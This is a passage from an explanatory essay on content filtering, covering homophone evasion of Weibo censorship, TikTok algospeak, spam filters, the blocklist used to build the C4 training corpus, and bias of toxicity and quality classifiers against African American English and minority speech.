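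| Outcome | Original wording | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible | 552 | 576 |
| Vanished individually | 31 | 177 |
| Vanished along with the account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Posts disguised with homophones were slightly more likely to become visible at first (95%, compared with 91% of the originals), but after 48 hours there was no significant difference.

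The best-known result is that disguised posts lasted three times as long as the originals, an average of 3.94 hours instead of 1.3. These averages cover only posts that disappeared individually, which just 31 of the originals did. They leave out the 195 originals that disappeared when Weibo blocked or froze an account, so they are weak evidence about how long a typical post survived. The test was also mild because the accounts had no followers and many of the posts concerned old news, which probably explains why more than half of the originals stayed up.

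The evidence that readers could understand the disguised posts is stronger. The researchers paid 22 native speakers to read the altered posts, with three readers for each post. The readers reported difficulty in 2.85% of 1,824 readings, but worked out all the original words in only 30%. They knew that some words were homophones, but had none of the context that a follower of the account would have.

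Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues then estimated how much work it would take Weibo to respond. If Weibo blocked the homophones automatically, it would also block an average of 47,000 harmless posts a day for each censored keyword. Across the study's 422 keywords, that came to nearly 20 million posts, or about a fifth of everything people posted. Staff could check the matches instead, but a censor who reads 50 posts a minute would need more than 15 hours to get through 47,000. Checking the matches for all 422 keywords would take about 6,600 hours a day, or more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts, which is expensive but feasible for a large company under government orders. A language model could now do much of the reading.

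### Algospeak and the fear of a secret list

TikTok users call this kind of coded writing "algospeak". They write "seggs" for "sex" and "unalive" for "kill" or "suicide", hoping to get past the platform's automatic moderation. In the summer of 2022, three researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators they had found by searching for such codes. Many of the creators made videos about sex education, LGBTQ life or race that, as far as they knew, broke none of TikTok's rules.

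One of them, who taught about sexual assault, said that TikTok had removed a video for harassment because it contained the written word "harassment". Partly obscuring the word avoided the problem. Another creator lost a video with a diagram of a vulva while explicit material and hate speech stayed up. The creators generally found that TikTok soon recognized altered spellings such as "s3x", and that new words lasted longer. Daniel Klug, who co-wrote an early academic study of algospeak, describes the same sequence in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*. "The platform learns," he says, and people then move on to new codes, images or gestures.

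These are impressions, because none of the creators could see how TikTok made its decisions. One creator reposted a video on LGBTQ issues until TikTok promoted it on the eleventh attempt, by which time it contained many coded words. The codes may have helped, or it may have been chance. When the interviewers searched TikTok for 70 known codes, only three returned no videos. For those three, TikTok showed a reminder of its rules or a crisis helpline.

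Many people use algospeak without any such experience. According to BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), they believe that platforms keep secret lists of forbidden words, and they change their behaviour whether or not this is true. The article also quotes a YouTube spokesperson who denies that the company has a list of banned words. In *We are going to kill "unalive"*, Dash (2026) suspects that in some cases nobody is willing to use the plain word and find out what happens. The Daily Dot reported that when TikTok users began calling protests in Los Angeles a "music festival", they couldn't tell whether TikTok was suppressing the subject.

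Platforms encourage such guesses by saying little about how they moderate. They fear that an explanation would help people cheat, and Lowd and Meek's work suggests that it would, at least for a while. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) points out that this secrecy leaves creators losing income to errors they can't understand. The EFF recommends the approach of Tracking Exposed, a group of engineers who collected data from volunteers' browsers to find out what platforms promote and demote.

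The linguistic anthropologist Kendra Calhoun calls the result "linguistic self-censorship". In an interview with the University of Illinois, she said that TikTok's practices most burden people society already marginalises. A test like Kaiser's would miss this harm, because writers change their words before posting, so the filter blocks nothing. Someone who searches for the plain word may still not find the post.

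People who post hateful content don't always need to disguise it. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) tracked far-right TikTok videos built around shared sounds and found that very few disappeared, even when the text or audio was openly hateful. It suggests this is partly because TikTok relies on users to report such videos.

The codes people use to hide harmful material can last a long time. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese video platforms, and found 13 types of coded term with stable meanings. Stable codes should be easy to add to a blocklist, but these consist of innocuous-looking words and metaphors, so blocking them would also catch innocent videos.

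*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tried to measure how disguising words affects both detection and understanding. It tested seven language models on 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation at five levels of disguise. As the disguise grew heavier, the models detected less of the misinformation, but they were also worse at interpreting the altered terms. The study did not test people, who may understand disguised terms better than the models did. The Chinese readers had little trouble with homophones, and a community that invents a code already knows what it means.

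### Why email stayed usable

Evasion did not defeat spam filters. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) reported receiving about 45 spams a day, of which about one a week, or one in 315, reached his inbox. Spammers could change their spelling as easily as Instagram users could, but spam filters had several advantages over word lists.

Some filters responded by learning from constant feedback. Graham proposed two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that every deleted message became a labelled example. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* gives one user's results with POPFile, a filter that learns from corrections. It reached 95% accuracy within a day, 97% within a week and nearly 99% after two months. Graham also wanted each person's filter to learn from that person's mail, so that it would follow their definition of spam and a spammer who got past one filter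 might still be stopped by the next.

Filters could also use evidence about the sender. Each email has headers, which record where it came from and which servers handled it. Graham's filter counted the words in the headers along with those in the message, so it learned which addresses and servers sent spam and which belonged to people its owner trusted. Spammers could easily respell "Viagra", but Graham guessed that innocent-looking headers would be harder to produce than innocent-looking text.

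Earlier filters show how much this mattered. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) dates the first papers on the method to 1998. The better of two early filters caught only 92% of spam and wrongly blocked 1.16% of real mail. Its developers had trained it on a few hundred messages. They had also ignored the headers, which Graham thought was probably the most important difference from his own filter. He later told USENIX, an association of computing professionals, that early filters' weak results had led people to conclude that filtering wouldn't work.

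Filters had to be retrained because, like fixed lists, they became less effective over time. Dalvi and colleagues wrote in 2004 that the only remedy then in use was to repeatedly rebuild the filter by hand. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a method for detecting spam blogs in which a group of classifiers detects when its performance may be slipping and retrains itself without new labels from people.

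Social media platforms can retrain their classifiers too, and TikTok apparently does, but they get less useful feedback. The recipient of a spam message doesn't want it and has good reason to report it. The followers of a pro-eating-disorder account or a far-right channel chose to follow it, so the people who see the most harmful posts are the least likely to report them. Some creators in the 2022 interviews also thought that hostile viewers reported harmless videos out of spite.

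Retraining can even increase overblocking. Once TikTok's system learns that "seggs" means "sex", it can detect the word in both pornography and a lesson about condoms. To tell them apart, it needs examples that people have labelled by purpose. Email users supply equivalent labels every day, because an email filter has to predict whether they want a message.

Spammers also depended on selling to strangers. Graham estimated that at best 15 people in a million responded to a spam, compared with 3,000 in a million for a mailed catalogue, so a disguise that made the sales pitch duller or harder to read could wipe out the profit. *Stopping Spam* (Graham, 2003) recommended combining filters with measures that raised spammers' costs, such as complaints to their internet providers. People who talk to each other in code have no sales to lose, so they can take their disguises much further before reaching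 the stopping point that Kantarcioglu and colleagues looked for.

Graham hoped that good filters would make spammers give up. They didn't, and spam is still a large part of all email, although most people see little of it. He also noticed that each false positive becomes more dangerous as a filter improves, because people who trust the filter stop checking the messages it catches.

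## What did a list of about 400 words remove from a training corpus?

In 2019, engineers at Google built a training corpus called the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. They discarded any web page that contained even one word from a list of about 400, whereas Graham's spam filter weighed fifteen words before classifying a message. Other researchers later rebuilt C4 without the list, so we can see what the list removed.

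### From search suggestions to training data

The list came from Shutterstock, a stock photography company that wanted to keep obscene words out of its recommendations and its autocomplete suggestions for searches. In the note accompanying *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), the company gives its test for including a word: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It admits that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures, and it invites anyone to add words.

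That is a reasonable test for search suggestions. If the software never suggests "sex", a customer can still type it, so wrongly blocking a word only adds a few keystrokes. Google's engineers used the same words to decide which pages to leave out of a model's training data.

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) built C4 to train a language model called T5, and describe both in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They started with Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, and removed repeated passages. They also discarded every page that contained a curly bracket (a sign of programming code), the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", or a word on Shutterstock's list. Their stated reason was usefulness rather than safety, since they thought offensive language,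 like placeholder text and code, was unlikely to help with their intended tasks, such as translation and answering questions.

Many pages carry a warning that Javascript should be enabled. The engineers deleted only the line containing the word "Javascript" from those pages, and they could have handled obscenities the same way.

The code behind the *Dataset Card for C4* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, shows that the filter matched only whole words, meaning those with a non-letter character on each side. It therefore ignored "Scunthorpe" and "Essex" but would remove an article on "sex-linked" inheritance, because a hyphen is not a letter. It also missed any plural that wasn't on the list. This may explain a Washington Post finding, reported in Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, that C4 contains the word "swastika" more than 72,000 times although the word is on the list.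 A search for "swastika" also finds "swastikas", which the filter would have let through.

In July 2022 Orr interviewed one of C4's creators about the choice of list. None of the nine engineers on the team was in charge of the data, and none wanted to impose a personal view of what counts as good web content. Google would not have let them publish their own list. Using an existing public list left the judgement to someone else. The creator called it "the best bad option", described the filtering as "bone-headed", and said the loss of text by and about marginalised people was "somewhat expected but not intended". This is one person's recollection three years later, but it is consistent with the published paper, where the list takes up a single line among the other rules.

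### Why long pages were the likeliest to go

Google's lawyers did not let the C4 team release the corpus, so the team published the code for rebuilding it. Running that code costs thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released one version of C4 with every filter applied and another with every filter except the word list.

| Version of C4 | Pages | Tokens | Average tokens per page |
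|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Removed by the list | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

A page here means the text from one web address, as Dodge and colleagues explained in an earlier version of the paper, and their tokens are roughly words and punctuation marks. The last row and last column follow from the other figures by subtraction and division. The list removed a much larger share of the text than of the pages:

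$$\frac{395-365}{395} \approx 7.6\% \text{ of pages} \qquad \frac{198-156}{198} \approx 21\% \text{ of tokens}$$

The page counts are rounded. Hugging Face's exact counts show a loss of 7.3% of pages, which would make the average removed page nearly 1,500 tokens long. With either set of counts, the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed.

Most of this could come from the rule itself, even if long pages were no more obscene than short ones. Suppose each token has the same small chance $p$ of being a listed word, regardless of the tokens around it. A page of $n$ tokens stays in the corpus only if none of its tokens is on the list, and the probability of that is

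$$(1-p)^n$$

Longer pages are less likely to pass the filter. If each token has a probability $p$ of 1 in 6,000 of being a listed word, the filter removes about 8% of pages with the average length of 500 tokens, which is close to the real figure. With the same $p$, it removes a very different share of pages of other lengths.

| Length of page | Chance of removal if one token in 6,000 is listed |
|---|---|
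| 100 tokens | 2% |
| 500 tokens | 8% |
| 1,400 tokens | 21% |
| 5,000 tokens | 57% |
| 20,000 tokens | 96% |

To predict the share of tokens lost, the model also needs a distribution of page lengths. A convenient choice is the exponential distribution, which has many short pages and a few very long ones. If the average length is $m$, the share of pages that survive is $1/(1+pm)$, and the share of tokens that survive is the square of that. Since 92.4% of pages survived, 85.4% of tokens should have survived, a loss of about 15%. The actual loss was 21%. The gap could be explained by page lengths varying more widely than the exponential distribution, or by long pages tending to cover subjects in which listed words are common. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

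The assumption that tokens are independent ignores two features of real text. First, listed words cluster, because a page that uses one will probably use it again. A single use is enough to remove the page, so for a given number of listed words in the corpus, the filter removes fewer pages than the formula predicts. Second, $p$ depends heavily on the subject. A patent can run to thousands of tokens without an obscenity, and Google's patent site supplied more text to C4 than any other website. A leaflet on safe sex might contain a listed word in its first sentence.

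The one-match rule is harsh on long documents. It removes a discussion thread with 5,000 harmless words and one swear word, just as it removes a page of solid obscenity. A filter that counted matches per thousand words would treat them differently.

### What the removed pages were about

To find out what the list had caught, Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 removed pages and used software to sort them into 50 groups by their most distinctive words. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. The others included groups on medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

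The list's precision was probably above 31%, by an unknown amount. Some of the remaining groups consisted of hate speech, which a filter for offensive language is supposed to remove. The researchers also labelled whole groups, so a group on health could contain some pornography and a sexual group could contain some harmless pages. If the sample is typical, about 20 million of the removed pages were not in a sexual group.

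The audit also looked at pages that mention particular kinds of people. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often a mention $m$ and a removal $r$ occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(m, r) = \log \frac{P(m, r)}{P(m)\,P(r)}$$

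A positive value means that the blocklist removed pages with the term more often than average. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored highest, above terms for race and ethnicity.

Some of these pages were pornographic, so the researchers read a random sample of 50. Of the removed pages they read, they judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. If the researchers read 50 pages for each word, these percentages correspond to 11 and 18 pages. With samples of that size, the true figures could be from about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

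Most of the removed pages in these two samples were therefore the kind the list was meant to catch. But the samples show little about how much ordinary writing on gay and lesbian life the list removed. Measuring that would take a test like Kaiser's, and nobody collected harmless pages about same-sex marriage or contraception to check how many it blocked.

### Whose English the list removed

The audit did measure the share of pages lost for each dialect. Dodge and colleagues used an existing model trained on 60 million tweets, the places they were sent from, and census data on who lived there. The model estimates the probability that a text belongs to each of four categories: African American English (AAE), Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English and "other". The researchers labeled each page with its most probable category and compared the two versions of the corpus.

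| Most likely dialect | Share of pages removed by the list | Share of pages in the finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |

These rates average about 6.3%, a little below the overall loss of at least 7.3%. That gap is much too small to explain the differences between dialects.

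Page length can't account for the differences in removal rate either. In the simple model, a removal rate of 42% instead of 6.2% would require pages more than eight times as long. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of page in a different web corpus and found that those labelled AAE were shorter on average. The listed words must have been much more common in AAE pages. One reason is that the list contains a reclaimed slur that many people find less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, and a word filter has no information about the speaker.

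The dialect labels are the weakest part of the method, because the model that assigned them learned from tweets, and most web pages look nothing like tweets. Deas and colleagues repeated the count and found 447,032 pages labelled AAE without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a drop of 37%. They then asked three AAE speakers with training in linguistics or language technology to read just over a thousand of the labelled texts, mostly from the filtered corpus. The table gives the share in which the readers found any features of AAE.

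| Model's probability that a page is in AAE | Pages in which readers found AAE features |
|---|---|
| 50–60% | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 23.0% |

The readers disagreed with the model's labels most often where its confidence was highest. Many of the wrongly labelled pages were strings of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne, which resemble the vocabulary of the tweets but are not anybody's speech. Between 12% and 15% of the labelled pages also shared long runs of words with hip-hop lyrics. The 42% figure therefore applies to pages whose vocabulary resembles tweets from Black neighbourhoods, and most of those pages may not have been in AAE.

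The evidence is stronger for the direction of the finding than for its size. Deas and colleagues also used software to search for 17 grammatical constructions found in AAE, such as "He be driving" for a habitual action. All 17 became less frequent after filtering, and the order of the most common ones changed. Grammar is a more reliable sign of dialect than a rapper's name, although this test still used pages that the tweet-based model had selected.

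Only about 166,000 of the pages the list removed, or roughly 0.6%, were labelled AAE. Without the list, AAE would still have made up just 0.11% of the corpus. The list made AAE scarcer, but most of the scarcity came from what Common Crawl had collected and what the other rules had kept.

The list also removed some of the text its users wanted to exclude. Deas and colleagues' readers found more inappropriate and stereotyped text in the version of C4 made without the list. But they still judged 28.9% of the labelled pages in the finished C4 unsuitable for a model to imitate. Many of these pages contained listed words with altered spellings or asterisks, presumably disguised for other readers or other filters. The readers often disagreed about what was inappropriate, so the exact percentage is unreliable.

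### What the list did to trained models

Google used C4 to train T5 and also LaMDA, a language model whose training corpus was 12.5% C4, according to Orr. Dodge and colleagues argue that models trained on a corpus like C4 will perform poorly on text by and about minorities. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing models trained on text filtered with and without the list.

Raffel and colleagues came close to such a test. They trained one model on C4 and another on a version without any of the cleaning rules, and the model trained on C4 did better on every task. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-comprehension tests, it scored 71.4 and the other model scored 68.0. But the uncleaned version also contained menus, error messages and many duplicates, so we can't tell from this comparison what effect the word list had, if any.

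Deas and colleagues point out that standard tests of language comprehension contain hardly any AAE, so the tests would probably not have detected the harm in any case. The engineers also had little reason to miss the 42 billion tokens the filter removed, because 156 billion remained and each model in the comparison was trained on only about 34 billion.

The list left one visible trace in T5. The engineers chose its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens by counting what was common in their filtered pages. The word "sex" had almost vanished from those pages, so T5 has no single token for it and splits it into "s" and "ex". A model can still learn the meaning of a split word, but only if the word appears often enough in its training data, and "sex" rarely appears in C4.

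### The auditors' advice

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build corpora from web pages. They argue that hateful or lewd text often contains no listed word, and that whether a listed word is offensive depends on who uses it and where. They also want anyone who publishes a corpus to document what the filters removed as well as what they kept.

The second recommendation has stronger support, because nobody could have known about the lost medical pages without comparing the two versions. The first rests on evidence from a single borrowed list and an unusually severe rule. The audit did not test a shorter list, a minimum number of matches, or a list used only to flag pages for a closer check. It also left open how a developer should remove pornography instead, and only later studies compared this list with classifiers. C4's losses discouraged RefinedWeb's developers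 from using such lists, but other developers kept using Shutterstock's.

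## Did classifiers treat minority speech better than word lists?

Dodge and colleagues advised developers to stop using word lists but did not test a replacement. The obvious candidate was a toxicity classifier, which scores how insulting, hateful or obscene a text is. In principle, it can distinguish a slur aimed at a stranger from the same word used between friends. Social media companies already used such classifiers to find hate speech, and by 2019 researchers were checking how the classifiers treated Black and gay users.

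One of the best-known classifiers is Perspective, a public tool from Jigsaw, a sister company of Google. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores for sentences with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" had a toxicity score of 6%, but "I saw his ass yesterday", an ordinary way to say the same thing in African American English, scored 95%. Shutterstock's list contains "ass", so C4's filter would also have removed a page with the second sentence.

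### How the bias gets into a classifier

A classifier learns whichever words separate toxic examples from harmless ones, even if the words are innocent. In 2018 Dixon and colleagues found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to statements such as "I am a gay man". Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trace this to Perspective's training examples, comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where words for identities such as "gay" occurred disproportionately in the comments that people had labelled toxic.

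Suppose "gay" occurs in 300 of 10,000 toxic comments and in 50 of 10,000 harmless ones. Graham's spam filter, without the extra weight it gives to legitimate mail, would multiply the odds that a comment is toxic by six if it contained the word. The other words in "I am a gay man" are neutral, so "gay" alone determines the score. Perspective uses a more complicated calculation, but it was also trained on examples in which "gay" appeared disproportionately in toxic comments.

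The way researchers search for training examples lets dialect influence a classifier. By one estimate, between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse, so labelling random tweets yields few abusive examples. Most researchers search for suspicious keywords instead. For a widely used dataset published in 2017, Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a public list of hate-speech vocabulary, in effect using a blocklist to choose the classifier's examples. They paid crowdworkers to label 24,783 of the results, and the workers labelled 83% of them hateful or offensive. Some of the search terms were common in AAE, so the dialect was overrepresented in the dataset, but AAE tweets that used none of the terms were excluded.

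The people who label the examples also add bias. Sap and colleagues estimated how likely each tweet was to be in AAE, using the same tweet-based dialect model that Dodge and colleagues later applied to C4. The estimate correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the 2017 dataset, and with "abusive" at 0.35 in a larger dataset of about 100,000 tweets. These correlations alone can't show that the labels were unfair, since AAE tweets that contain a search term might really be ruder than average.

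Sap and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment in which they asked new workers to judge 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. They showed one group only the text, showed a second group the tweet's likely dialect as well, and asked a third to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

| What the workers knew | Could offend someone | Offensive to the worker |
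|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race of the author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same in all three groups, so the extra information must have changed the judgements. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also didn't test whether a classifier trained on the new labels would make fewer mistakes.

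Choosing better-informed labellers doesn't guarantee that a classifier will treat minority speech fairly. One of the datasets that Davidson and colleagues examined had labels from feminist and anti-racism activists. A classifier trained on it flagged tweets in Black-aligned language as sexist almost twice as often as tweets in white-aligned language.

### Error rates on tweets

Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the two datasets, tested it on tweets they had held back, and counted both false positives and false negatives.

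| Training set | Mistake | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Called offensive when the label was something else | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | Passed as harmless despite a hateful or offensive label | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | Called abusive when the label was something else | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Passed as normal despite an abusive, hateful or spam label | 4.2% | 30.5% |

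The classifiers overblocked AAE and underblocked white-aligned English, but this did not show in their overall accuracy. The first classifier matched the workers' labels on 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. The workers had labelled nearly all the AAE tweets offensive, so a classifier that flagged almost all of them would usually match. It wrongly flagged 46.3% of the AAE tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive. Since it made errors on only 5.7% of all AAE tweets, this unusual group can have been no more than about 12% of the total. The 46.3% figure also treats a flag as correct whenever the workers had labelled the tweet offensive, and the experiment suggests that they were too harsh.

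To see what happens with ordinary tweets, Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets and ran them on random samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in Black-aligned language and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned language. Of the 11 comparisons they made, nine showed significantly more flags for the Black-aligned tweets. These are the main ones:

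| Who labelled the training tweets | Verdict | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (25,000 tweets) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Crowdworkers (25,000 tweets) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Crowdworkers (92,000 tweets) | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Crowdworkers (92,000 tweets) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Researchers (20,000 tweets) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
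| Researchers (17,000 tweets) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Activists (7,000 tweets) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The widest gaps came from the dataset that Davidson himself had helped to build.

These are rates of flagging, and nobody checked which flags were mistakes. Part of the gap reflects vocabulary, since a reclaimed slur was 15 times as common in the Black-aligned tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the slur, most gaps shrank and some reversed. Among these tweets, the classifier trained on the smaller crowdworker set labeled 57.8% of the Black-aligned ones and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. Black speakers typically use this form of the word without malice, so the rate for Black-aligned tweets should be lower, but the classifier still flagged more than half of those containing the slur.

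The dialect model may exaggerate the gap, since it relies partly on the same words that the classifiers treat as abusive. Sap and colleagues avoided this problem by using tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey. On average, the classifier trained on the 25,000 tweets gave tweets by Black authors a 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors. This gap is smaller than the one between dialects, as one would expect, because many Black Americans don't write in AAE on Twitter.

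### Were the classifiers still matching words?

The classifiers in Davidson's audit worked much like a word list. They gave a weight to each word and each phrase of up to three words, then added up the weights. Newer models use word order and context, which should help with words whose meaning depends on the sentence.

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested this with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They trained one version on each of the two crowdworker datasets and applied both to AAE tweets. They then replaced each swear word in about 6,000 tweets with a milder one of similar meaning and ran the classifiers again.

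| Training set | Flagged with the original words | Flagged after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller set (hateful or offensive) | 98.6% | 66.0% |
| Larger set (hateful or abusive) | 95.7% | 56.5% |

The biggest change was in hate speech, the most serious category. The classifier trained on the larger set gave that label to 27.9% of the original tweets but only 5.5% of the reworded ones. It had treated the swear words as evidence of hatred, much as a blocklist would. Almost all of the tweets were probably harmless by Twitter's standards, since they were still online when the researchers collected them.

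More than half of the reworded tweets were still flagged, so the listed words can't fully explain the flagging. Imperfect rewording accounts for some of the remaining flags. In a hand check of 50 tweets, 11 still contained a swear word or had changed in meaning. Harris and colleagues also looked for four kinds of AAE grammar, including the habitual "be", and found that tweets with these features were flagged about as often as AAE tweets in general. Grammar is therefore unlikely to be a main cause, but it can't be ruled out, because the researchers never compared the tweets with the same sentences in standard grammar.

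Drag performers are a harder case for any filter, because they use insults affectionately. Linguists call this "mock impoliteness" and have described it as a way for LGBTQ people to learn to cope with hostility. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens and found that it rated a significant number of their accounts more toxic than those of white nationalists. The comparison does not give an error rate, and white nationalists can express their views politely. But no single threshold on an account's average score could flag the white nationalists without also flagging those drag queens.

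### From moderation to language models

By 2021 researchers were using toxicity classifiers to make language models less offensive, and the classifiers' bias carried over to the models. Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied several such methods to an existing model. Some methods trained the model further on text that had passed a toxicity check, and others adjusted its word choices as it generated text. All of them made the model worse at predicting text, and the decline was larger for AAE and for text that mentioned minority groups. Human readers also found that the quality of the output fell more when the prompt was in AAE. Xu and colleagues attributed these disparities to accidental associations in the toxicity datasets.

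Filtering before training had a similar effect. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind tested several ways to reduce toxicity, including training on a version of C4 without the pages that Perspective scored as highly toxic. The interventions lowered the measured toxicity of the models' output, but they also made the models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. After the strongest interventions, human raters often disagreed with Perspective, judging outputs harmless that it had scored as toxic.

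These experiments come closer than the C4 audit to showing harm in a trained model, because they compare models with and without the intervention. But they measure how well a model predicts certain kinds of text, and a user might not notice a small decline in that.

A quality filter can disadvantage the same writers even when it does not screen for toxicity. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 favoured pages that resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate articles as high quality if they came from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not match other reasonable measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of a news source.

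Deas and colleagues, whose readers checked the AAE pages in C4, found the same pattern in newer data. In the 12 corpora they examined, AAE made up as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the automatic filters they tested, whether for language, toxicity or quality, were more likely to keep mainstream white English than AAE. A page has to get past several filters in a row, so these differences compound. If three filters each keep 95% of mainstream pages and 80% of AAE pages, 86% of the mainstream pages pass all three, but only 51% of the AAE pages do.

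### Seven filters on the same web pages

Unlike these studies, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compared word lists with classifiers on the same web text. It used five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. The researchers used software to find people's names in each document and look them up in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. They found an average of 128,025 mentions per sample. They sorted the people into men and women, and into Western and "post-colonial", a group that also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

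They then applied seven filters. Two were word lists: Shutterstock's and a shortened version of Hatebase. Three were toxicity classifiers: Perspective, which Google used for Gemini; profanity-check, which the developers of the Pile corpus used; and a FastText classifier used for Dolma, the corpus behind the first Olmo models. The last two were quality filters built on GPT-3's method. One was trained on Wikipedia and the other on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended. The table shows the share of mentions each filter removed.

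| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3% |
| Hatebase list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality (OpenWebText) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

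All three classifiers removed far less than Shutterstock's list, but two were more lopsided. FastText removed mentions of Western women at about 3 times the rate for Western men, and profanity-check at about 4 times, compared with 1.8 times for the list. Perspective was nearly even, but it removed so little that this hardly matters. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted a sentence as toxic only if Perspective gave it a probability of at least 0.8, and a lower threshold would have removed more.

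Some of the gap between women and men comes from material that the filters were meant to catch. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the lists and classifiers removed, but it was not in the top five before filtering. For post-colonial women, "model" rose into the top five. The study did not check which of the removed sentences were harmless, so its figures don't measure the rate of overblocking.

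The word lists still made some odd matches. The five Hatebase entries that matched most often included "married to" and "of white". One of the most frequent matches for Shutterstock's list was "dick", which is also a man's first name, and every test sentence named somebody. If the list removed many sentences about men called Dick, it inflated the figure for men and made the gap between the sexes look smaller than it was.

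The classifiers often flagged different sentences as toxic. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and FastText 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences Perspective did, and FastText flagged 77% of them. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences FastText did, or about 950. Together these two flagged about 3,860 different sentences, of which only a quarter were flagged by both. A developer who replaces one with the other will remove a similar amount of text, but most of it will be different text.

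Quality filters turned out to be poor at removing toxic text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that the lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. Both therefore removed flagged sentences at a lower rate than the rest, and they left the corpus with a higher proportion of them than before:

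$$\frac{0.693}{0.55} \approx 1.26$$

After the OpenWebText filter, flagged sentences were proportionally about 26% more common. Some of those flags were surely mistakes, given entries like "married to", but a developer can't rely on a quality filter in place of a safety filter.

### Does a small loss matter?

A bias in removing 0.4% of a corpus might be too small to worry about, and the benchmark allows a rough check. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering. The next table shows how many of the removed mentions were of women and what share of the remaining mentions were, calculated by multiplying each group's removal rate by its number of mentions.

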